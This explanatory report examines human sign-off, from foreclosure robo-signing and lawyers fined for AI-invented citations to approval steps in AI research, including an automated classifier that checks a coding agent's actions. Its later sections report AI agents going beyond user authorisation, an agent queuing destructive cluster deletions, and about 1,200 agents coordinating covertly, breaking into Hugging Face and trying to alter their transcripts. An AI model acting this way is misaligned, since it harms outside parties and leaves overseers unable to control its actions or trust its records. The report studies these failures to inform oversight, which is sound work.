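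Jeffrey Stephan, who led one such team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else all day. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath. Stephan said he checked little beyond the borrower's name and the figures, and did not sign in front of a notary, although the affidavits stated that he had. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large banks soon halted foreclosures too.

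Federal bank regulators then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies. The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, so a careful signer would not have saved most of their homes. But a few foreclosures should have been stopped because the borrower was protected by military service, had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a modified repayment plan. Someone who read the whole file could have noticed these problems. The regulators did not fully retrace borrowers' payments, so they may have missed cases where the company had the debt wrong.

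In February 2012 the five largest mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was help for borrowers, such as reduced debts, and people who had already lost their homes received about $1,480 each. Few of the employees who signed faced charges. Lorraine Brown received the best-known prison sentence, five years. She ran the document company DocX while its staff put false signatures on more than a million mortgage documents.

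### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. Language models sometimes invent court decisions that look real, but a lawyer can usually catch one in a minute or two by searching for it in a legal database.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York. One lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed it, without checking the cases. Six of the cited decisions did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they kept defending the citations after the court questioned them. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for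 the accuracy of what they file.

Judges have since punished lawyers who merely signed a filing. In a 2025 case against Walmart in Wyoming, the lawyer who had drafted a motion with AI was fined $3,000 and removed from the case. Two colleagues whose names were on the motion but who had not read it paid $1,000 each. That July, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case and wrote that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not enough to stop the problem. In September, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

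The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By December 2025 it held more than 700 decisions from around the world, most of them from that year. Many involve people who represented themselves without a lawyer. The rise doesn't prove that penalties fail to deter, because far more lawyers were using AI in 2025 than in 2023, and nobody has counted the filings in which a signer found an invented case and removed it. An invented case is also unusually easy for an opponent to expose, whereas a real case that the AI has subtly misdescribed is more likely to get past both sides.

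### Control and blame

Vasquez's prosecution looks most like a moral crumple zone. She got a criminal record, and Uber, which had removed the other safeguards, did not. But Elish's idea is about people with little control, and Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Uber could have foreseen that somebody would stop watching after dozens of uneventful trips, and it was in a better position than any single operator to prevent that. Either of them could have prevented Herzberg's death, so both share responsibility for it.

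The copilots of flight 447 had less practical control, since their training and instruments had left them badly prepared. Yet the blame moved from the crew to the companies, the opposite of what Elish describes, although this took 17 years and the blame may move again. The foreclosure signers also had little control over how their work was organised, and their employers paid. Cigna's medical directors were in a similar position, and the patients sued the company.

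The lawyers and the Hyatt engineers were not in a moral crumple zone, because they had the authority to refuse and the skill to find the error, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone denied them the time. Gillum's defence still resembled Elish's argument, because he said he had no control over the people who made the fatal drawing. If the court had accepted that defence, an engineer could have escaped responsibility by not asking what the fabricator was doing.

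Much of the difference in outcomes comes from the legal duty attached to a signature. An engineer's seal or a lawyer's signature creates a personal duty, and a board or judge can punish a breach without proving what harm it caused. Pilots and safety operators sign nothing comparable for each decision, so a court has to work out who caused the accident, and the French courts disagreed about that. A signature makes blame quicker and easier to assign, which gives clients, regulators and the public a reason to keep requiring one even when the signer no longer checks much.

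Liability does not necessarily make signers check. Gillum and the sanctioned lawyers were personally liable and still did not check, although these files would not include colleagues who checked because they feared losing their licences. Liability can only encourage checks that the signer is able to make. A lawyer who risks a fine can look up every citation before filing. But Stephan had about a minute for each document, so he could have read the affidavits properly only by signing far fewer, and GMAC controlled how many there were.

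## Human approval in AI research: what is required and what has been measured

AI companies ask people to approve work at several points between an idea and a finished model. None of the main AI laws requires anyone to approve individual research steps, so most of these sign-offs depend on company policy or habit, and a company can drop them quickly. In 2026 Anthropic largely dropped the most frequent one, a programmer's approval of an AI agent's next command.

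### Where people still approve work

| Approval point | What the person decides | What requires it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's single actions | Whether a command may run | Company policy and product settings | Automated checks are replacing the prompts |
| Research plans | Which question to pursue and how to test it | Mostly habit | People usually set the goal, but agents can design the experiments |
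| Code changes | Whether to merge new code into the shared codebase | Company policy, or habit on small projects | People still review, increasingly alongside an automated reviewer |
| Large training runs | Whether to commit the computing power | Company policy and budgets | The EU requires notice of the largest models but not permission to train them |
| Release | Whether customers may use the model | Company policy, which some laws make companies publish | Senior staff decide for the whole model |

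The number of items to review differs enormously between these points. Anthropic estimates that developers using Claude Code, its programming agent, must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts, whereas a company releases only a few large models a year. A company can easily take a week to review each model before release, but it could not take even an hour to review each command.

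### What AI laws say about sign-off

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable general models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest of them. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify who makes this decision, and it gives nobody outside the company a veto.

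SB 53 can still turn a company's policy into something like a mandate. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so if the framework names an official who must approve each release, the developer risks a penalty by skipping that approval. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reason for it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company follows its procedures, but most of the experiments will have finished long before they visit.

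The European Union's AI Act has a stronger rule on human oversight. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must design them so that people can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, which recognizes people from a distance by their faces or other features, the Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a full sign-off mandate, and legislators could presumably write one for AI research too.

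The EU's AI Act does not require human sign-off for AI research. It does not list AI research as a high-risk use, and it exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training reaching 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will. Training can continue without the Commission's approval.

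The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither commitment requires a person to approve research steps. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, could in principle add some approvals.

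All of these rules put duties on the company, whereas an engineer who stamps a piece of work is personally responsible for it. AI researchers need no licence, and no law requires one of them to be in responsible charge of a training run.

### Company frameworks and proposals on self-improvement

Companies' own safety frameworks come closer to specifying who must sign off. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave similar decisions to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. These people approve the model as a whole but not each of the thousands of steps that produced it.

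Both companies also treat AI that speeds up AI research as a risk in itself. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed that if a model could fully automate AI research, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or when it expects them to, and AI is a plausible cause in either case.

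Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it may be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found only that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Informed people may disagree for months about whether the company has crossed such a threshold, so safeguards that depend on it can start late.

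At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other researchers from China and the West called for several red lines on AI development. Under one of them, an AI system could replicate or upgrade itself only if people had expressly approved this and helped to do it.

Such a rule would need to define self-improvement, a difficulty that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also raises about regulating AI companies. Claude already writes most of the code at the company that develops it. If every code change Claude writes counts as self-improvement, people would have to approve so many that approval could easily become a formality. If only the decision to train a successor counts, one person could give it proper attention, but that person would be approving months of work that nobody else may have read closely. The red line does not specify which of these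 would need approval.

### How Claude Code's prompts gave way to an automated check

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and many stopped paying close attention. Some avoided the prompts by turning on a setting that let the agent do anything. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative for these users.

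Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without any check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can usually undo an edit. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reconsiders the same information with more careful reasoning.

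The classifier sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which human reviewers usually see. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

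At that stage, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise have used no check. It wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

By August, Anthropic had a lower opinion of how most users handled the prompts, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It reported that users approved 97% of action prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

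Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Their settings are better evidence that many no longer wanted to check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

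A user may also reject a plan without having found an error in it, because reading it made them realise they had left out a requirement or because they prefer another approach. Still, people who reject two plans in five are using the approval to direct the work. Users see a plan before the agent has done much, and it describes the work in terms they can judge, whereas a single command often means little to a user who hasn't followed everything before it.

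In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade each session for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm at least as serious as deleting records from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also excluded sessions that the safety systems had not flagged and accounts that had not agreed to share their data.

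Regardless of this comparison, an automated check has a practical advantage because testers can attack it repeatedly and engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the company had not only fitted the classifier to the examples. Organisations can test human signers the same way, by planting errors for them to catch, but few test their signers at all, and a signer's fatigue is harder to fix than a weakness in a classifier.

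Auto mode is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, including work on the company's own models. In one long session there, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person goes back to approving actions. Claude can also ask a person directly for a decision.

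On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Claude Code was first released as a research preview in February 2025, so it had asked for human approval by default for about 18 months. By comparison, United kept a third pilot on the 737 for 13 years after the regulator certified the plane for two. Anthropic didn't need a regulator, arbitrator or union to agree to the change, and many of its customers had already found ways around the approval requirement.

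### Code changes and human review

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

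The amount of code does matter for review, though. Engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it, but unless they can read eight times as much, some of it must get less attention. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not keep up with Claude, and reported that this had already happened inside the company. The article links this to Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can get.

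Anthropic responded by adding an automated reviewer, which checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is not a fair comparison with the engineers, because the analysis covered only bugs they had missed. It also suggests that the reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs too. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags sound code, which would help to show how much work it creates for people.

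The company also reports that staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier, even on its hardest tasks. Claude's success rate on open-ended problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These results are consistent with Claude needing less correction, but people may also correct a machine less because they trust it more. Another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had needed to make corrections, so a session with an unnoticed error could count as a success.

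### Choosing experiments and training runs

People have kept more control over research questions than over individual experiments. In an April 2026 project described in the same article, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing.

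Humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. Nobody had to approve individual experiments, because the score showed whether each idea had worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a person still had to judge how much a good score meant.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude makes better research decisions than its staff. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude what to do next using only the information available at the time. A separate Claude model, shown how each session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It favored the suggestions of the best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model in April 2026 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher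 had made a strong choice, the judge favored the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

A company could gain a lot by letting the model overrule researchers who are going wrong, but it would lose whenever the researcher was right, and nobody knows for certain which is the case when the decision is made. A reviewer who can compare the researcher's suggestion with the model's may therefore still be useful, although this test didn't measure whether people choose well between them.

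Large training runs remain further from full automation. METR found in autumn 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic saw signs that such contributions might come soon. Large runs also use a lot of expensive computing power, so companies have a strong reason to have somebody approve them, whatever the law requires.

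### How much of the extra code reaches a release

If people slow the later stages of software development, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a code-hosting site. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools and when they started.

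The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI privately. They matched the pairs on activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before adoption. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method itself didn't produce an effect.

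The study covers three generations of tools: software that completes a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of work | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
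| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The earlier tools show the same decline. Code completion alone increased lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI output X and human effort H count equally, a single stage with this elasticity produces

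Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose X and H both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, Y rises to only about 1.24, and even unlimited AI output would bring it no higher than 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the researchers' full model has several stages, but the example shows why writing code faster eventually stops helping. Doubling the human effort, or using an AI tool that made each hour of it twice as productive, would double the ceiling.

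This is good evidence that AI speeds up writing code more than shipping products, but weaker evidence that review causes the gap. The researchers inferred human bottlenecks from the way the gains shrink, and didn't measure how long each change waited for approval. Many public projects have only one active developer, who can release anything without permission. The gap may also arise because developers have to decide what is worth building, or because they put more code into each release without releasing more often.

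Some of the constraint lies outside the development process. The researchers found that the number of new apps rose moderately overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may have needed longer to find them. Faster approval by developers would not solve either problem.

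### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that human bottlenecks have not prevented faster AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

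According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's scores on its own version of an index that combines many AI tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

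METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this leaves out the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Counting this increase brings AI's share below 50% in Tadepalli's model.

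This disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since the company may have bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive. The disagreement still matters for policy. Tadepalli thinks the result favours rules that restrict computing power for research. Such rules would slow the work even if reviewers noticed no problems, but they would not stop a particular bad experiment.

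Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be consistent with Anthropic's statement that human review had already become a bottleneck, because a bottleneck can slow the work without preventing it from getting faster, for instance if the company keeps finding ways to relieve it.

Outsiders can't examine the basis for this finding because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the redactions included the analysis of various bottlenecks. The public therefore doesn't know how much attention METR gave to human approval, or how much delay it found.

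### How both findings can hold

Demirer and colleagues found that a large increase in code led to a small increase in releases, while METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Progress at Anthropic also seems to have risen by much less than the researchers' output, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to.

Cotra roughly estimates that in late 2026, researchers' work would have to increase tenfold for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast. Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, researchers have to find better methods two to three times as fast to double the pace of improvement. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to rise by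 the square of the desired speedup in finding methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

By this account, AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but progress is only twice as fast. Cotra notes that staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, although people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate also assumes that AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, which Tadepalli disputes. Even if researchers were really only five times as productive, most of that gain would not have shown up in the models' scores. In Cotra's model, however, the loss comes from limited computing power and harder problems, and the model includes no delay from human approval.

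The two studies also measure different things. The GitHub data count releases, so a developer's tenth release of the year counts the same as the first, even if it is far better. METR's index measures how capable the models are, so Anthropic could double its rate of progress without releasing models more often. METR also included internal models that no customer had used and that had not gone through final approval for release.

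Anthropic is also unusual in that it can build tools to relieve its own bottlenecks. It has replaced most approvals of single actions with a classifier and added an automated reviewer for code. Many of the developers in the GitHub study, by contrast, used AI tools from before 2026 and relied on their projects' existing review. The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated applies while people still do the later stages. If a machine takes over one of these stages, the stages that people still do become the limit.

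Neither study shows how much time human approval adds to AI research. With fewer approvals, progress at Anthropic might have more than doubled, or it might have been much the same because experiments were also waiting for computing power. A company could find out by checking its own records for how long each change waits for a reviewer and whether other work could have gone ahead in the meantime. It would also need to know how many serious errors the reviewer stopped to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

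## How far the precedents carry over to AI research

A company that has never timed its approvals can still work out how much delay they could cause. The delay depends mostly on how much of a project's time approvals take up once AI has sped up everything else, and on how many items each reviewer has to approve.

### Speed and Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction s of the original time can't be shortened and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

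S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

S cannot exceed 1/s, however large k gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, where the part that can't be shortened is the part that needs human thought.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including five days of sign-off. If AI does the other 95 days of work 20 times as fast, that work takes 4.75 days and the whole project takes 9.75, which is about 10 times as fast as before. Even if AI did that work instantly, the five days of sign-off would remain, so the project could go at most 20 times as fast. If sign-off were cut to half a day, the project would go about 19 times as fast, and the limit would rise to 200 times.

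| Speed of the other work | Speedup with 5 days of sign-off | Speedup with half a day | Project time saved by the shorter sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.05 | 4.5% |
| 5 times | 4.2 | 5.1 | 19% |
| 20 times | 10.3 | 19.0 | 46% |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 69.0 | 76% |
| No limit | 20 | 200 | 90% |

If sign-off took 5% of a project's time before AI, cutting it by 90% would have shortened the project by only 4.5%. Once the other work goes 20 times as fast, the same cut nearly halves the project's length. The companies that automate the most therefore have the strongest reason to shorten their approvals, even if the approvals take no longer than before.

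The formula describes a single project whose steps happen in sequence. If the five days are mostly spent waiting for a committee to meet, researchers can work on something else and the company loses little. But if a reviewer has to work for all five days, the reviewer's hours limit how many projects can finish. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Gustafson's law, which says that people given more processors can take on more work instead of finishing the same job sooner. Taking on more work is less help to a company building a series of models, each of which depends on the one before.

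Amdahl's law also treats the human share of the work as fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that this human-only share shrinks as AI improves. A mandate would interfere with that process, because a legally required human approval remains a human task however capable the AI becomes, until somebody changes the rule.

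### Volume

A reviewer with six hours to review 40 code changes can spend nine minutes on each. If AI raises the number of changes eightfold, to 320, the time for each falls to about 67 seconds. Code per engineer at Anthropic has grown by the same factor.

If the reviewer keeps spending nine minutes on each change, 280 changes join the queue every day. After 20 working days, 5,600 are waiting, enough to keep the reviewer busy for another 140 working days. Alternatively, the reviewer could give every change 67 seconds or check only 40 of the 320 each day.

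If a nine-minute review catches 80% of errors, reviewing a random one-eighth of the changes would catch 10% of all errors. A hurried look at every change would do better if it caught more than 10%. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who were poor at spotting dangerous commands, caught slightly more than that. But carefully reviewing a sample also lets the company estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, which hurried approvals don't allow, and the company can pick the riskiest changes instead of choosing at random.

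Public code gives some idea of how human review works in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares AI projects on GitHub in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the same kind of projects from late 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the later period. Where AI use was not visible, somebody other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes. But by June 2026 reviewers wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, and only 36% as many where AI use was visible. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, though it fell less in projects that were active throughout.

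It looks as if reviewers are keeping up the formal step while paying less attention to each line. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, or that authors had already fixed problems flagged by an AI reviewer. Commercial data suggest that both the review queue and the number of unchecked changes can grow. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*, a blog post, cites figures from the software company Faros AI on more than a thousand teams. Review time rose by 91% among developers using AI, and in a later update, waits were longer and more changes were merged without review. The post also cites a Cisco study in which reviewers' attention dropped sharply after about 90 minutes, so it is optimistic to assume that a reviewer can stay careful for six hours.

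A project can also limit which proposed changes reach its reviewers. According to *the final bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, the open-source project Pi automatically closes changes proposed by people it doesn't trust. This saves reviewers time, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to do it. Having a machine review the code first is more popular. *Agentic Code Review* reports that more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an AI agent.

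### Why mandates survive

In many of the precedents, a mandate outlasted its original purpose because someone other than the employer wanted to keep it. One reason was liability. An engineer's seal, for example, lets a licensing board hold somebody responsible without first proving what caused an accident. In AI research, a flaw may go unnoticed until after a model's release, thousands of changes later, and laws such as California's SB 53 penalize the company. Legislators could make a named person responsible, as Britain did with audit partners, but have not done so for AI research.

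Licensing bodies also have an interest in keeping the sign-off requirement, since they exist to decide who may sign. AI research has no such body, and building one would take time. For engineers, forty years passed between the first state licensing law and the last.

Unions kept the third pilot at United for 13 years because they could strike, and because their members would lose work if the position went. AI researchers have had less reason to defend approval steps, since AI has so far made them more productive, but they have shown some willingness to act together. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow the work down is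 different, though, from demanding that a person approve each step.

Insurers can require human sign-off by refusing to cover work done without it. They probably have less influence over AI research, because many research mistakes cause losses only for the company that made them, while losses from the worst imaginable mistakes would exceed the limit of any policy.

Public trust also protects human sign-off less in AI research than in aviation or medicine. Passengers may object to losing a pilot, but few people know who approves a training run, so a company could drop that approval without much protest. An accident could change this quickly. Massachusetts required an engineer's stamp on risky gas plans within four months of the Merrimack Valley explosions. A comparable disaster is probably the most likely route to a strong sign-off law for AI research.

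### Why sign-offs lose their substance

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person who supervises a machine may be badly placed to correct it. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises the argument, automation leaves people to monitor the machine, the role they are worst at. It also takes away the routine work that would have given them the experience to step in, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). A more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice, and its remaining failures tend to be unusual.

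*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes too far in stating this as a general rule: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Most of the long-haul crews who lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 coped well enough, despite spending much of their careers watching an autopilot. But there is some evidence of the effect in programming. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These experiments tested learning, so they don't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. Some researchers may be getting less practice at reading code, though. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

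Reviewing is harder when errors are rare. If one change in 50 contains a serious mistake, someone who reviews 40 a day encounters one almost daily. If it is one in 1,000, they encounter one about every five working weeks and get little practice at recognising it. They also get little sign that they are missing anything. *Looks Fine to Me* notes that users may keep reviewing and approving an agent's work while paying it only superficial attention, and a log of their approvals would look much the same as if they had reviewed it carefully.

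Pressure to get through more work has the same effect, as it did at Cigna. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop that included people from leading AI companies. Participants thought that faster progress and strong competition would probably leave less time for human review as research was automated. They also expected the work itself to become harder for people to read.

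Better procedures can help. Poland's counsellors had to give a reason for changing the software's answer but not for accepting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing too, and auditing a sample of approvals, because people can fill in a form as carelessly as they click a button. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* compares a form that nobody checks to a rubber stamp.

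AI research therefore has all the conditions that turned other sign-offs into formalities, but only weak versions of the forces that kept mandates alive.

### How AI laboratories differ from the precedents

| | Precedents | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Who can repeal the rule | Usually a legislature, regulator, arbitrator or both parties to a contract | Usually the company alone |
| Whether outsiders enforce it | Courts, licensing boards, inspectors and unions | Some legal penalties for breaking published policies; evaluators whom the company invites |
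| How fast the machine changes | Often the same equipment for years | New models within months |
| Whether errors are visible | Within a day for a drawer of pills, after years for an audit | At once for a crashed experiment, possibly never for a flaw in training data |
| Competition | A law usually binds every rival | Each company bears the cost of its own rule |

The most important difference is probably that AI companies can drop a sign-off requirement on their own. United needed its pilots' agreement to remove the third cockpit seat, but Anthropic could make auto mode the default by changing a setting. Elevator owners had similar freedom but were slow to replace equipment that still worked. AI companies can replace an approval prompt with an automated check much more cheaply.

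Outsiders see only part of what happens in these companies. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies for research or don't specify what to report. They raise the option of embedding outside inspectors, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

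AI systems also change faster than anyone can study them. The Swedish breast screening trial began recruiting in 2021 and reported its final results in 2026. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The systems studied in a five-year trial of human review would be out of use by the time the results were reported.

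In AI research, the system under review may also hide its mistakes. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work. None of the automated aircraft, mammogram readers or claims software in the earlier cases did anything like this. The nearest parallel is the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, after which auditors had to inspect the stock as well as the paperwork. An equivalent rule for AI research would require that reviewers get logs the agents can't alter.

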